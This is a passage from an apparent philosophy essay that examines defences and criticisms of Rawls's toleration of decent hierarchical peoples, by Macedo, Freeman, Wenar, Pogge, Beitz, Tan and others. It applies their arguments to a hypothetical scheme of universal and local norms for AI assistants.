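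Macedo's argument only works if everyone in the society takes part in governing it, as he recognises. He requires that the political system include every group, give it a voice and respond to what it says. These are demanding tests, and he thinks a society that passes them deserves full respect even if it has an official religion and closes some offices to women or minorities. But a society can hear and answer every group without letting every group take part in governing. Kazanistan's non-Muslims can object to a policy and get a reply, but they cannot choose the rulers or remove them. If the rulers override their objections and make a mistake, it is hard to see why the non-Muslims should share responsibility for it. The argument would be much stronger for a society that gave all its members a vote and then chose non-liberal laws.

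### Freeman on social cooperation

In *Rawls*, Freeman defends the view that justice begins inside a society by arguing that social cooperation differs in kind from cooperation between countries. People cannot opt out of their society, and it enforces its rules on them, so its terms have to be ones that everyone can reasonably accept. Relations between peoples normally rest on treaties and go no further than the treaties say. Without society, people would also have no property, family or language, and would not develop their powers of reasoning. Cosmopolitans reply that global trade and institutions also profoundly affect people's lives, so the difference is only one of degree. Freeman answers that societies can survive and even flourish with little outside contact, but nobody becomes a developed person without a society.

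On Freeman's account, the list of human rights is short because it includes only the rights that people need for any social cooperation at all. Slaves are not cooperating, because their masters compel them. Liberal rights are further rights that belong to cooperation among people who think of themselves as free and equal. In *The Law of Peoples, Social Cooperation, Human Rights, and Distributive Justice*, Freeman (2006) concludes that liberal peoples should not impose on decent peoples liberties that those peoples "cannot endorse".

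The argument gives a good reason to think that people owe more to members of their own society than to foreigners, but it supports toleration less well. If a society shapes its members so deeply and they cannot escape its power, then having an inferior position in it is a serious wrong, and one might expect outsiders to be more concerned about it. Freeman's claim about endorsement also depends on the idealising assumption that members of a well-ordered decent society generally accept its common good idea of justice, even when they disagree about how to apply it. In a real society, some members would want the liberal liberties and could easily endorse them. Freeman accepts that liberal peoples may help a democratic movement against an outlaw regime but not against a decent one, which would be hard on these people.

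### Does respect encourage reform?

Rawls also hopes that toleration will make decent societies more liberal. All societies change gradually, and he sees no reason why decent ones cannot reform themselves in their own way (§7.3). Their officials have to answer dissenters, and this can slowly change the common good idea of justice. He thinks that recognition by liberal peoples encourages such reform and that withholding respect might stifle it. He adds that liberals should have some confidence in their convictions. If liberal democracy is better than the alternatives, as he believes, a decent people may be more likely to see this when others treat it with respect.

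This argument depends on facts more than the others do, because it claims that decent societies can reform from within and that respect speeds up the reform. Rawls's only support for the first claim is the change in women's rights in Kazanistan, an imaginary country he created. He gives no evidence for the second. Macedo wrote in 2004 that virtually all societies seemed to be moving towards constitutionalism, representative institutions and markets. He also quotes Lee predicting in 1994 that the systems of government in China, Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam would change, though not into copies of Western ones. The trend Macedo described may not have lasted, and even if it did, it wouldn't show why countries liberalise. They might do so because others respect them, because others pressure them, or because they get richer.

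The defenders also warn that intervention can fail. Macedo cites wells that UNICEF and others helped to provide in Bangladesh, which led to massive arsenic poisoning, as a warning about acting in places that one does not understand. Freeman argues that one society can rarely set up lasting liberal institutions in another, because they need citizens who already see themselves as free and equal. He expects foreign subsidies for reform to be ineffective and to cause resentment, though he argues here from the theory and doesn't offer cases. These are reasons not to impose institutions or pay for them. Refusing to recognise a government as an equal is a much milder measure, and it might fail for different reasons or not fail at all.

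To test Rawls's claim, one would have to compare decent peoples that liberal governments accepted as equals with similar peoples that they left alone but did not accept as equals. This would be difficult, since Freeman thinks no existing society seems to meet the description of a decent hierarchical people. One could look at countries that come close, but critics would probably dispute the choice.

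The rest of Rawls's case also depends partly on facts. In §10.1 he says that if history, together with political and social thought, showed that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive, the case for liberal democracy would be made. He notes that the Copenhagen Convention of 1990 defended democratic rights in this way, as a means of protecting other rights. Rawls does not try to refute this view, and he also leaves the question open in note 16.

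Rawls claims that firmly established liberal societies have not fought one another since 1800 (§5.4), and he treats this as close to an empirical regularity. But he defines decent peoples as peaceful. If he is right about the history, it gives liberal peoples a reason to want liberal neighbours, while their trust in decent neighbours has to come from the theory or from experience with a particular country.

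### Churches and universities

Some people think that equality matters between individuals, and that it is inconsistent to treat a society as an equal unless it treats its own members as equals. Rawls replies in §8.4 that equality can also hold between groups when it is appropriate to the matter at hand. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on certain policy questions, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. Some universities choose their presidents by consulting recognised groups, and others hold elections in which even undergraduates vote, sometimes with more votes for people of higher status. It can still be right to treat these universities as equals. In the same way, a people that sincerely holds a non-liberal idea of justice can reasonably ask other peoples for equal treatment.

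The examples answer the charge of inconsistency, because they show that a hierarchical group can sometimes have a good claim to equal treatment despite its internal inequality. But Rawls says only that such treatment is proper "in certain circumstances", so he still has to show that relations between peoples are among those circumstances.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison of decent peoples with churches and universities. A Catholic who disagrees with her bishop can leave the Church, and while she stays, the state protects her rights as a citizen. A member of Kazanistan has no such protection from a higher authority and can leave only by emigrating. Freeman's own account makes this difference larger, because he stresses that society is coercive and that people have no choice about belonging to one. Churches and universities also mostly ask for a hearing from a government that then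 decides, whereas peoples in the Society of Peoples have no government above them and make the rules themselves.

### Legitimate but not fully just

Rawls concedes in §7.3 that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles, and that permitting this injustice requires strong reasons. He thinks the value of mutual respect and its effects on reform override the lack of liberal justice in decent societies. He also doesn't call doctrines reasonable if they deny full and equal liberty of conscience. In §9.2 he places those that allow some measure of it between the fully reasonable and the fully unreasonable.

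The philosopher Leif Wenar (2004), in *The Unity of Rawls's Work*, explains how a society can be called unjust and others still be required to accept it. He distinguishes justice from legitimacy, which concerns when a government may use coercive power. In a liberal society, coercion is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably accept. Wenar finds a more general principle behind *The Law of Peoples*: political power over persons is legitimate only if the basic structure of their society is acceptable to them, "regarded as decent and rational". Decent persons are willing to follow the terms of a decent scheme of cooperation, even at some sacrifice to themselves, as long as others do the same. Liberals will not think Kazanistan's laws are just, because they do not come from ideas of freedom, equality and fairness. But liberals can still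 recognize that its government has the authority to make those laws, which is why interference would be intolerant.

Liberals already draw this distinction at home. A voter may think that a tax law is seriously unjust and still accept that parliament had the right to pass it. The comparison is imperfect, since the voter had the same say as everyone else. Wenar's principle, which is his own reconstruction, makes legitimacy depend on what people would accept if they were decent and rational, not on what they do accept, so a non-Muslim's rejection of the rule on high office does not make it illegitimate. The liberal principle idealises too, but it depends on what people could accept as free and equal. A cosmopolitan will ask why the non-Muslim isn't entitled to the liberal test.

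Wenar (2006), in *Why Rawls is not a Cosmopolitan Egalitarian*, argues that Rawls cares more about the legitimacy of global coercion than about the luck of being born in one country or another. This reading makes Rawls's book less puzzling, although Wenar admits that the book shows no direct concern for individuals. Wenar (2001), in *Contractualism and global economic justice*, thinks that Rawls's approach has advantages over the views of Beitz and Pogge but cannot produce principles for the whole global economic order, so he proposes a cosmopolitan original position for economic questions. Someone could therefore accept a law of peoples for war and intervention and still want individuals to be the parties on other subjects, perhaps including AI.

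### Do decent peoples only ratify?

One can also object that Rawls gives decent peoples too little say. Liberal peoples first adopt the eight principles. Decent peoples then adopt the same eight, and Rawls presents this second step as a way for liberals to assure themselves that their foreign policy is reasonable. He does not describe what would happen if decent peoples wanted a ninth principle or understood human rights differently. Their agreement is also almost guaranteed, because a society that is aggressive or violates human rights does not count as decent and isn't asked.

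Rawls does not discuss this form of the objection, but in §17.1 he answers a related one, that his theory is ethnocentric or merely Western. He says that whether it is depends on the content of its principles, not their origin. The law of peoples requires of other societies only what they can reasonably grant without accepting a position of inferiority. It offers decent peoples equality with other peoples without requiring them to give up their religious institutions, and they can hardly complain that such equality is a Western idea.

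Freeman suggests that Rawls has liberal and decent peoples agree to the principles separately because a joint negotiation might look like a bargain, in which liberal peoples gave up on spreading their liberties and decent peoples gave up claims to liberal peoples' wealth. Liberal peoples would adopt the same principles even if every society were liberal, so they are not making a concession.

This is a fairly good reply for principles such as keeping treaties and not starting wars. They are old and most governments already profess them, so it matters little who wrote them down first. The reply is less satisfying for new principles. If liberal peoples wrote the universal AI norms and then checked that decent peoples could live with them, decent peoples would have no part in making the rules. The complaint therefore supports something closer to joint drafting, which Rawls allows for federations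 and similar bodies, but joint drafting brings back the bargaining that his procedure avoids.

### Which arguments carry over to AI

Applied to the Rawlsian AI scheme, a step that neither Rawls nor these defenders take, his reasons support different parts of it.

The value of belonging to a culture supports local AI norms. The way an assistant talks about religion, family or the country's history is becoming part of public life, and a people has some reason to want a say in it. This reason doesn't extend to assistants in other countries, because Kazanistan's members can enjoy their own public culture whatever assistants do in Norway. Macedo's argument from self-government also supports local norms, to the extent that the members really govern themselves.

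The hope of reform also supports tolerating local norms, but only if its factual claims are true. Under this argument, liberal governments would leave Kazanistan's local norms alone and wait for dissent to improve them. They also would not offer, for instance, cheap access to AI models in return for looser restrictions, since Rawls advises against subsidies for liberal reform. The argument does not cover a local norm that stops people from using an assistant to express dissent, because dissent is supposed to bring about the reform. Evidence that accepting a people as an equal encourages reform would also be a reason to give that people a voice in universal norms, but there is little such evidence so far.

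Only the argument from respect directly supports an equal voice. If liberal peoples alone wrote universal AI norms that also bound Kazanistan, they would put it in the inferior position that Rawls says no people should have to accept. But Norway deserves respect too. If Kazanistan proposed a universal ban on religious satire, it would have to defend the ban with reasons that Norway could share, and Norway could refuse. Kazanistan could refuse a universal guarantee of satire on the same grounds. Wenar's principle of legitimacy has a similar result, since rules that coerce people everywhere would have to be acceptable to both decent and liberal persons. There would probably be few universal norms, and local norms would govern much of what matters to individuals.

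The other two arguments do not support either power. Rawls's point about begging the question defeats a quick argument for sanctions against Kazanistan's local norms, but there may be a better one. The comparison with churches shows that a hierarchical society can have an equal voice without contradiction, but not that it should have one. The comparison may even suggest a limit on that voice. A government that consults two churches as equals about the law on religious schools does not let either vote on what the other may preach, and voting on a universal norm about religious satire would come close to that.

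## Pogge and Beitz: why the scheme represents peoples and not persons

The scheme follows Rawls in filling the international original position with representatives of peoples, so the non-Muslim woman whom Kazanistan bars from high office has no voice of her own on universal AI norms. Thomas Pogge, who studied under Rawls, and Charles Beitz both criticize this choice. Neither discusses AI here, but their objections apply to any scheme that copies this part of Rawls's theory.

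Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, responds to Rawls's 1993 lecture, some details of which Rawls changed before the book came out. Pogge accepts that a just world can contain non-liberal societies, and that securing human rights is a main demand to make of their institutions. For the sake of argument, he also grants that humanity divides neatly into peoples and that representatives of these peoples choose the international rules. He calls these representatives "delegates" to distinguish them from the parties who represent citizens in the domestic original position. His main aim in this paper and a later one is to show that Rawls should limit economic inequality between countries, but much of his reasoning also applies to individual rights.

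Rawls was not always so definite about whom the delegates represent. In his brief sketch of international justice in *A Theory of Justice*, he mentions on a single page both persons who do not know their place in their own society and representatives of states. Pogge observes that in the lecture Rawls settled on representatives of peoples without giving a reason to prefer them.

### Whose interests count

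Pogge starts from Rawls's account of a single society, in which the parties in the domestic original position choose principles by asking what would be best for the persons who will live under them. He imagines that these parties learn that their society is one of many, and that they must instruct a delegate who will represent it at a meeting about international rules. They would certainly ask her to protect the institutions they have just chosen. But they chose those institutions for the sake of individuals, so they would also want her to consider how the international rules affected the same individuals in other ways. Rawls's delegate has no such instructions, because she treats a just domestic regime as an end in itself. Pogge concludes that anyone with a liberal view of domestic justice should want the delegates to represent persons.

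The delegate's instructions have an odd consequence in a famine. Pogge argues that, under the rules of Rawls's 1993 lecture, international justice would require food aid only for a people that could maintain just institutions if it were less poor. Feeding anyone else would be an ethical duty, but not a duty of justice. Rawls added a duty of assistance in the book, but its purpose is still to make a just or decent regime possible.

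Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, compares Rawls's domestic and international theories. The table follows his comparison and adds detail on citizens' interests from Rawls's *Political Liberalism*.

| | Within one society | Among peoples |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties choose | A standard for comparing different ways of organising the society's institutions | Rules of conduct for peoples |
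| Whose interests count | Individual citizens | Liberal and decent peoples |
| Which interests count | Acting on a sense of justice, forming and revising a view of the good life, and pursuing the view one holds | Independence, equality, and the stability of the people's liberal or decent institutions |

Pogge uses the term "normative individualism" for the view that only the interests of individual human beings should count in settling moral questions. Rawls follows this view in his domestic theory, where an association such as a church matters only to the extent that individuals choose it and identify with it. He drops it in his international theory, saying openly that the international original position is "fair to peoples and not to individual persons". Pogge objects that Rawls never properly defends the change. In Rawls's example of Kazanistan, the country's delegate protects its independence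 and its consultation hierarchy, but has no reason to argue for a woman's own interest in holding office.

Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, sees a dispute between two kinds of liberalism. Roughly, cosmopolitan liberals judge international rules by their effects on individuals. Social liberals, among whom Beitz counts Rawls, leave justice between individuals largely to each society and want international rules to protect the conditions in which societies can achieve it. Beitz takes Rawls's version seriously because it might support much the same policies as cosmopolitanism from more conservative premises, leaving cosmopolitans little to object to in practice. He suspects that the policies would differ more than Rawls suggests, including on human rights, but says nobody can know how much until there is a cosmopolitan theory as detailed as Rawls's. He expects differences because Rawls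 tends to treat societies as moral agents, with their own interests and a lasting capacity for responsibility.

Lasting responsibility is useful in international relations because it explains how a treaty can bind a country after the government that signed it has gone. But it also makes people answer for decisions they had no part in. Pogge mentions later generations and those at the bottom of a decent hierarchical society, who cannot take part in politics but still live with the consequences. If Kazanistan's government agreed to a bad universal AI norm, its non-Muslims would have to live with it.

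In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone suggests a reply for Rawls, which is that individuals themselves may have an interest in the self-determination of their people. Rawls does not list this interest in his domestic theory, but there he assumes a closed society with no outsiders, so its citizens can take self-determination for granted. Once the theory includes other societies, the interest may need to be added. A people's right to govern itself would then be a group right justified entirely by what it does for the group's members, with no need to treat the group as a kind of person. Maffettone presents this as a conjectural interpretation of Rawls and leaves open how much weight the interest should have.

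This is a good answer to Beitz, because it lets Rawls represent peoples without treating them as agents with interests separate from their members'. But it makes Rawls's position more vulnerable to Pogge. If self-determination matters because of what it does for individuals, then it also matters which individuals benefit, and Kazanistan's self-determination does less for the woman than for the Muslims who can hold its offices. It is also hard to see why the delegates should act on this one interest of individuals and ignore the rest.

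Nili (2010), in *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, defends Rawls's coherence by reading *A Theory of Justice* through Jean-Jacques Rousseau. According to Nili, Pogge reads the book as a theory about any social system in which people make competing claims on scarce goods, so it applies to the world as much as to one country. Nili's reading centres instead on self-respect, which Rawls calls perhaps the most important primary good (something citizens need whatever else they want). Rawls writes that self-respect in a just society depends on the public affirmation of everyone's fundamental rights and liberties, not on income. He found a similar idea in Rousseau, who thought that people need others to recognise them as equals and need political institutions to secure this recognition. On this reading, a person's public standing comes from the sovereign institutions of her own people, so Rawls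 can represent peoples and still be concerned with individuals.

The Rousseauian reading gives liberal citizens a personal stake in their country's institutions, but it fits Kazanistan badly. Kazanistan's institutions publicly affirm that only Muslims may rule, so if self-respect requires public recognition as an equal, they deny it to non-Muslims. Nili suggests that a decent people can earn respect by publicly affirming its members' fundamental rights. Kazanistan does affirm the rights on Rawls's short list, but that list does not include equal standing, which the reading depends on. Nili claims only that Rawls can be read as coherent. He thinks the law of peoples fails anyway, because it is too far removed from the actual world to guide foreign policy.

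Pogge also objects to representing peoples because it is unclear which groups count as peoples. He asks about the Kurds, the Chechens, the Maori and the Sami, some of whom live across several states or as a minority in one. He also asks whether a person can belong to more than one people. Rawls could adopt Freeman's suggestion that a people is a population that cooperates under one set of basic institutions. This would settle most cases, but it would leave the Kurds without a delegate of their own and dependent on governments that may be hostile to them. Representing persons instead would avoid the problem.

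### What liberal delegates would choose

Even if the delegates do represent peoples, Pogge thinks the liberal delegates would want more than Rawls's short list of human rights. The 1993 version already left out freedom of speech, democratic rights and equal liberty of conscience, and Pogge cannot see why delegates of liberal societies would agree to these omissions. He also cannot see why delegates of hierarchical societies would accept even the short list, since a society may be able to honour a right without wanting to bind itself to it. He therefore expects Rawls's two meetings to produce two different laws of peoples.

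Pogge's doubt about the hierarchical delegates applies less to the book, because the delegates of decent peoples there already aim to protect their members' human rights, but the question about the liberal delegates still applies.

Freeman's answer, as Tan reports it in *International Toleration* (2005), is that liberal delegates care only about the justice of their own society. Behind the veil of ignorance, a delegate acts as an agent for her own people and has no reason to make other peoples liberal. She does want them to be at least decent, because outlaw states threaten everyone's peace and security. Freeman thinks history shows that even a state that abuses only its own population is a potential danger to others. The delegate therefore insists on basic human rights everywhere, but her people's interests give her no reason to insist on elections abroad.

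This exposes a gap in Pogge's argument. He supports his claim about the delegates by describing what people "really committed to a liberal conception of justice" would want for persons everywhere. But Rawls's delegates are not there to act on such convictions, and it is not obvious that they would ask for more under the instructions he gives them.

However, Freeman's reply depends on a claim about which governments are dangerous. If Rawls is right that established liberal societies do not fight each other, a delegate who cared only about her own people's security would have some reason to prefer liberal neighbours to decent ones. Freeman can reply that decent peoples are peaceful by definition, and that trying to make them liberal would cause conflict. That may be right, but then the delegate's choice depends on how real hierarchical governments behave and how they react to pressure.

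Maffettone argues that a longer list would be pointless. The liberal delegates know that they represent liberal peoples, which already guarantee freedom of speech and democratic rights at home, so they have no reason to guarantee the same rights again in international law. Maffettone rejects the reply that a second guarantee would make these rights safer if a liberal people later started to violate them, because the delegates are doing ideal theory, in which they assume that every liberal people complies with its own principles. Rawls deals with the risk of noncompliance at a separate stage of his theory.

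This argument would also make the short list of human rights unnecessary. Liberal peoples already forbid slavery at home, so an international rule against it would be just as redundant among them. Freeman's explanation of why the delegates include it anyway appeals to outlaw states, which have no place in ideal theory. Several of the eight principles, including the right of self-defence and the limits on the conduct of war, matter only if things go wrong. If the delegates can plan for an attack by another state, they can also plan for a liberal government that stops holding elections.

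Maffettone's other argument is better. International guarantees have the drawback of turning a people's domestic decisions into matters of international concern. The critics seem to assume that if liberal peoples protect a right at home, their delegates will want to write it into international law. Maffettone thinks this overlooks liberal peoples' interest in governing themselves. If all of them wrote one egalitarian principle of distribution into the law of peoples, for example, the citizens of one country could not later give it up by vote. Even basic liberties need adjusting to local conditions. A liberal people that suffers repeated terrorist attacks may decide to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and Maffettone thinks this decision belongs to its own public.

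Liberal countries have sometimes accepted international limits on their self-government to protect individual rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, and a protocol adds regular free elections. An international court enforces these rights but leaves national governments some room to decide how to apply them. Maffettone could say that these countries were guarding against a return to dictatorship, which again falls outside ideal theory. Still, the example suggests that an international right can be general enough to leave a people considerable freedom, as a right to vote does not force every country to adopt the same electoral system.

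This matters for another objection that Tan reports, in which Beitz wonders whether Rawls gives too much weight to a "pre-theoretical" idea of toleration, one he holds before working out his theory. A theory of international justice should help us decide which societies to tolerate. If Rawls assumes from the start that any acceptable theory must tolerate decent peoples, he has already decided the matter. Tan uses this point against Rawls's claim that demanding liberal rights at the outset would beg the question against decent peoples. In Tan's view, liberals cannot know whether such a demand is intolerant until they know what justice requires.

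We can test Beitz's suspicion by imagining a world in which every people is liberal. If the delegates would choose the same short list there, Rawls did not shorten it to suit decent peoples. Freeman and Maffettone both think they would. But the value of self-determination gives the delegates a reason to keep the list general, not to leave out democratic rights altogether. They could include freedom of speech and a right to vote in broad terms and let each people work out the details. It is hard to explain why the list stops exactly where decent peoples could still accept it, unless Rawls was already looking for terms they could accept. Beitz's objection therefore seems to hold, though Maffettone shows that a longer list has a real drawback for liberal peoples too.

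Pogge also notices that Rawls gives the delegates a thinner veil of ignorance than he gives the parties at home. A delegate knows whether her people is liberal or decent, whereas a domestic party does not know her client's religion or idea of a good life. But a thicker veil would not obviously help Pogge. A delegate who might represent either kind of people might well choose a short list of rights to be safe, because a long list would exclude decent peoples from good standing, while a short one would still let liberal peoples guarantee as many rights as they like at home. An individual who did not know which country she would live in would face a very different choice.

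### A global original position

Tan allows that Freeman may be right about delegates of peoples, but replies that the delegates should have represented persons from the start. Liberals believe in the well-being of individuals, so he thinks their theory has to start there. Representatives of individuals in a global original position would not know whether their clients were citizens of Norway or non-Muslims in Kazanistan, so they would want international rules that protected liberal rights everywhere, not only the rights on Rawls's list. Tan adds that everyone surely has an interest in being free to form, pursue and revise an idea of the good life, and that only citizens of a liberal society have a right to do so.

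A devout member of Kazanistan's majority may disagree, because she might have no wish to revise her faith and might value living in a society whose laws and public life support it. Tan could reply that an unused right does her no harm, while its absence seriously harms someone who wants to leave the faith, so a representative who does not know which of them she represents should choose the right. That is true of the devout woman's own right, but if her neighbours exercise theirs, she may lose the religious society she cares about. The choice depends on how the representatives weigh that loss against the dissenter's. Liberals already have a view about this, which gives some support to Rawls's charge that the global original position begs the question.

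A meeting of peoples is biased too, since the dissenter's only delegate speaks for the devout majority. Those who think individuals matter most will probably prefer the bias of the global original position, but defenders of decent peoples will not, so neither device can settle the question for both sides.

Rawls also has a practical worry about treating the world as a single system of justice. Following Kant, he expects a world government to be either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil strife. Pogge answers that applying one standard of justice to the world does not require a world government. In Rawls's domestic theory, the parties choose a standard, which citizens then use to compare the institutions open to them. If a world government would endanger people's liberties, citizens applying the same standard would choose something else, perhaps a federation or an arrangement like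 the European Union. Pogge adds that if large governments are so dangerous, Rawls should have limited the size of a liberal society, and he did not. Pogge's answer seems right, since one can reject a world state and still think that international rules should be justified to individuals.

Pogge finds support for the global approach in Rawls's own assumptions. Rawls developed his principles for a closed, more or less self-sufficient society, and said that a theory of justice needs a closed system at some level. Only the world as a whole fits this description well. Nili answers that Rawls also assumed a sovereign state, and draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that demands of justice arise only between people who share a state. Pogge and Nili therefore disagree about whether sovereignty or interdependence makes principles of justice apply, and Rawls's assumption of a closed society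 does not settle the question.

Another advantage of choosing a standard rather than rules is that citizens can change their institutions as circumstances change and still judge them by the same standard. The delegates of peoples choose rules, and Pogge worries that later members of the Society of Peoples would have to live with rules that no longer serve them. He concedes that fixed rules might reduce errors and corrupt judgments, but asks why this matters more between countries than within them. Nili thinks that rules of conduct make sense where there is no sovereign to affirm people's rights publicly. The eight principles are very general and Rawls calls the list incomplete, so the objection is not especially serious for them. It would be more serious for universal AI norms, which would have to be much more specific.

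Some critics of the global original position do not defend Rawls either. Voice (2004) argues that theorists who extend the domestic original position to the world inherit its structural defects. Pogge also has reservations about the device, because he thinks that Rawls, in both of his theories, judges rules only by how people end up under them and ignores how the rules treat people. For example, a criminal law that sometimes convicts the innocent might prevent so much crime that everyone's liberty was safer overall. Someone who thought only about her own risks could accept this law. But citizens are responsible for punishments that officials carry out in their name, and Pogge thinks they should give these harms more weight than crimes that the law fails to prevent. By the same reasoning, an AI norm that requires an assistant to withhold information is worse than one that merely fails to require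 the assistant to provide it, even if the user ends up equally ignorant.

### Non-liberals at home and abroad

Rawls might explain all these differences by the need to accommodate decent societies. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, considers this Rawls's most promising explanation, but asks why non-liberals inside a liberal society do not get the same accommodation.

In 1994, Pogge compared the world to a liberal country. In such a country, Catholics and atheists can each live as they think best. But if one citizen wants the state organised like the Catholic Church and another wants a liberal state, they cannot both have their way, because a country can have only one constitution. Rawls would not make the constitution less liberal to please citizens who reject liberal values, and Pogge thinks the same reasoning applies to the world. In his example, the Algerians can have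 a religious state and the Americans a liberal democracy, but the world as a whole can be organised in only one way. If liberals believe that every person has an equal claim to freedom and dignity, he argues, they should support global institutions that express this belief.

Pogge therefore considers Rawls's toleration one-sided. The liberal delegates give up equal liberty of conscience, among other things, because they want terms that hierarchical societies can reasonably accept, while the hierarchical delegates get the law they like best. Pogge compares the liberals to the person in an old joke who won't take her own side in an argument. Freeman and Maffettone would deny that the liberals have given anything up, because they think liberal delegates would choose the short list of human rights anyway. The strength of Pogge's complaint therefore depends on the case for a longer list.

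Maffettone also replies to the comparison more directly, with an argument he takes from the philosopher Thomas Porter that liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing to comply with a liberal idea of justice for the right reasons. This covers both religious citizens who accept a liberal constitution at home and decent peoples abroad who accept the law of peoples. Liberals would then be following the same principle in both cases, so toleration abroad would not be a special favour.

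Porter's principle makes the domestic and international cases look alike, but non-liberals have to accept much less in the international one. Religious citizens in Norway have to accept free speech and an equal vote for everyone, whereas Kazanistan's rulers only have to accept the eight principles. The reply works if those principles are the right liberal view of international justice, which Pogge denies. His objection stands unless someone can defend the eight principles on other grounds.

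Pogge says that a just world has room for some non-liberal regimes, but also that liberals will want everyone to have the full list of human rights, including democratic ones. These claims are hard to reconcile, because few non-liberal regimes could meet that demand. A country with an official religion and equal political rights perhaps could, but Kazanistan could not. Pogge may therefore be closer than his examples suggest to Tan, who would give full standing only to liberal societies.

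Applied to AI, Pogge's comparison allows many sets of local norms but only one set of universal ones. A liberal who accepted his argument could let AI assistants in Kazanistan follow local norms on many subjects, and still refuse to weaken a universal norm when Kazanistan's government objected to it.

It is also unclear whether Rawls means the accommodation to be permanent. Pogge asks whether he would want the law of peoples to suit decent societies even if none existed. If so, Rawls has to explain why a world of liberal peoples should keep a place open for a kind of society that he considers morally flawed and hopes will become liberal. If not, he has to show that some decent societies exist, and he offers only an imaginary one. The domestic comparison is awkward for him here too, because he has no preference among the reasonable doctrines that citizens hold and expects them all to last,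 but he does prefer liberal societies to decent ones.

Maffettone can partly avoid this dilemma. On his account, Rawls includes self-determination in his theory for the sake of liberal peoples, so the same principles would make sense in a wholly liberal world. Decent peoples benefit because they are willing to comply with principles that liberals already had reason to choose. But if the short list can't be explained without decent peoples, as Beitz's objection suggests, then Pogge's question about what happens when they disappear still needs an answer.

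### Persons alongside peoples

Pogge also proposes a compromise in which the delegates speak for peoples but give some weight to the most important interests of persons. Even if liberals should accommodate people who reject normative individualism, he sees no reason to do so with a theory that ignores individuals entirely. The compromise would not impose a foreign idea on decent societies, because their own governments claim to care about their members' good. Pogge points out that defenders of non-liberal societies often say how secure and happy individuals feel in them, and how disoriented they would feel in a liberal one. This argument is about individuals' interests, so it is compatible with normative individualism.

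None of the replies gives a good reason to reject this proposal. Freeman describes what delegates would choose if they cared only about their own society's justice, but does not show that this should be their only concern. Maffettone's defence of self-determination and Nili's account of self-respect both rest on the interests of individuals. They therefore give the delegates a reason to protect peoples for the sake of persons, but no reason to overlook persons' other needs.

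How much the compromise would achieve depends on which interests count. Pogge suggests that the delegates should count at least the interests that both liberal and decent societies recognise. Doing so would not give the non-Muslim woman access to high office, because Kazanistan does not recognise her interest in equal political rights. It might give her a right to object to government decisions and get an answer, since decent societies must already allow this. If the delegates added this right to the list of human rights, she could claim it as a right of her own under international rules, though it might not protect her if she argued that Kazanistan's common good idea of justice was itself unfair.

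## Tan: toleration at the expense of dissenters

Kok-Chor Tan's criticism of Rawls is mainly about people who think their society's common-good idea of justice is itself unfair. Tan (1998), in *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argued that Rawls's 1993 lecture fails these dissenters. He extended the argument to Rawls's book in 2005, and Tan (2006), in *The Problem of Decent Peoples*, returned to it and also discussed intervention. He thinks only liberal societies should be in good standing in the Society of Peoples, but that nobody should invade the others merely for being non-liberal.

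### Doctrines at home, governments abroad

Rawls presents the toleration of decent peoples as an extension of what a liberal state does at home. The state respects religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, even non-liberal ones, as long as citizens pursue them within a reasonable political conception of justice. For instance, it does not make the Catholic Church elect its bishops. By analogy, Rawls argues, liberal peoples should respect a non-liberal society that follows the law of peoples.

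Tan replies, much as Pogge does, that liberals tolerate within their own societies non-liberal views about religion and the good life, but not non-liberal politics. Suppose a religious group in Norway stopped its members from voting in national elections. Rawls would call the group's doctrine unreasonable and expect the state to oppose it. But if Kazanistan denies some of its members the vote, he expects Norway to recognise Kazanistan as an equal.

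In *Toleration, Diversity and Global Justice*, a thesis that includes a version of the 1998 article, Tan explains why a liberal can't be neutral about politics as she is about religion. She needs institutions that protect her neighbours' choices about how to live from state interference, so she has to oppose anyone who wants institutions that don't. Rawls accepts something like this in *Political Liberalism*. He writes that if believers insisted that a people's salvation justified civil strife, liberals might have no alternative but to deny the claim, even though this would mean taking sides on religion.

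Tan wants a reason for applying a more lenient standard abroad than at home. In the 1993 lecture, Rawls says that starting from the idea of persons as free and equal would make the basis of the law of peoples "too narrow". Tan thinks this just means that political cultures differ, which nobody denied. Like Beitz, he suspects Rawls of adjusting the theory until some non-liberal governments could accept it. The result would be a modus vivendi, a compromise that people keep for the sake of peace, although Rawls insists that liberals tolerate decent peoples on principle.

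Tan seems right that the analogy fails, but the lenient standard might still have a good explanation. Norwegians share one constitution, so a group that wants a different one threatens everybody's rights, whereas Kazanistan can keep its constitution without changing Norway's. Liberals therefore have less reason to oppose non-liberal politics in Kazanistan if their aim is to protect their own institutions. But if they oppose it for the sake of the individuals who live under it, the border makes no obvious difference. Blake (2002) describes a similar split in *Toleration and Reciprocity*. He writes that reciprocal agreement within a society produces both stability and respect for individual moral agency, but that between societies one has to choose between them.

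Porter (2012), in *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, tries to supply the reason that Tan finds missing. He uses the principle about justification that Maffettone borrowed from him to answer Pogge. On Porter's reading, Rawls included decent peoples because they comply with liberal principles but cannot accept a fully liberal argument for them, so liberals have to look for an argument that decent peoples can accept. Critics usually assume instead that Rawls included them because of a prior view about which societies deserve toleration. On Porter's reading, Rawls would not be relaxing his standards for foreigners, because the duty to look for such an argument is part of liberalism. *The coherence and defensibility of Rawls' law of peoples*, a London School of Economics thesis, similarly argues that Rawls applied one idea of public justification in two political contexts.

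Porter's principle answers well the charge that Rawls bent his theory to fit the world. It also separates Tan's two cases, since Kazanistan follows the principles that apply to it and the religious group in Norway does not. But Tan, like Pogge, can still ask why the principles for Kazanistan require so little of it at home.

Under Porter's principle, liberals in Norway owe the justification to each believer as a person, but internationally they owe it to a people, represented by its government. The non-Muslim woman in Kazanistan may be willing to comply with liberal principles, and may even accept the argument for them, but this gives her no separate claim to a justification. Maffettone thinks Porter has given Tan a strong answer, but concedes that liberals are left with a conflict. Their idea of political justification requires them to respect some non-liberal societies that are not fully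 reasonable by their idea of social justice. He does not try to settle how much weight each idea should have.

### Objecting through the hierarchy

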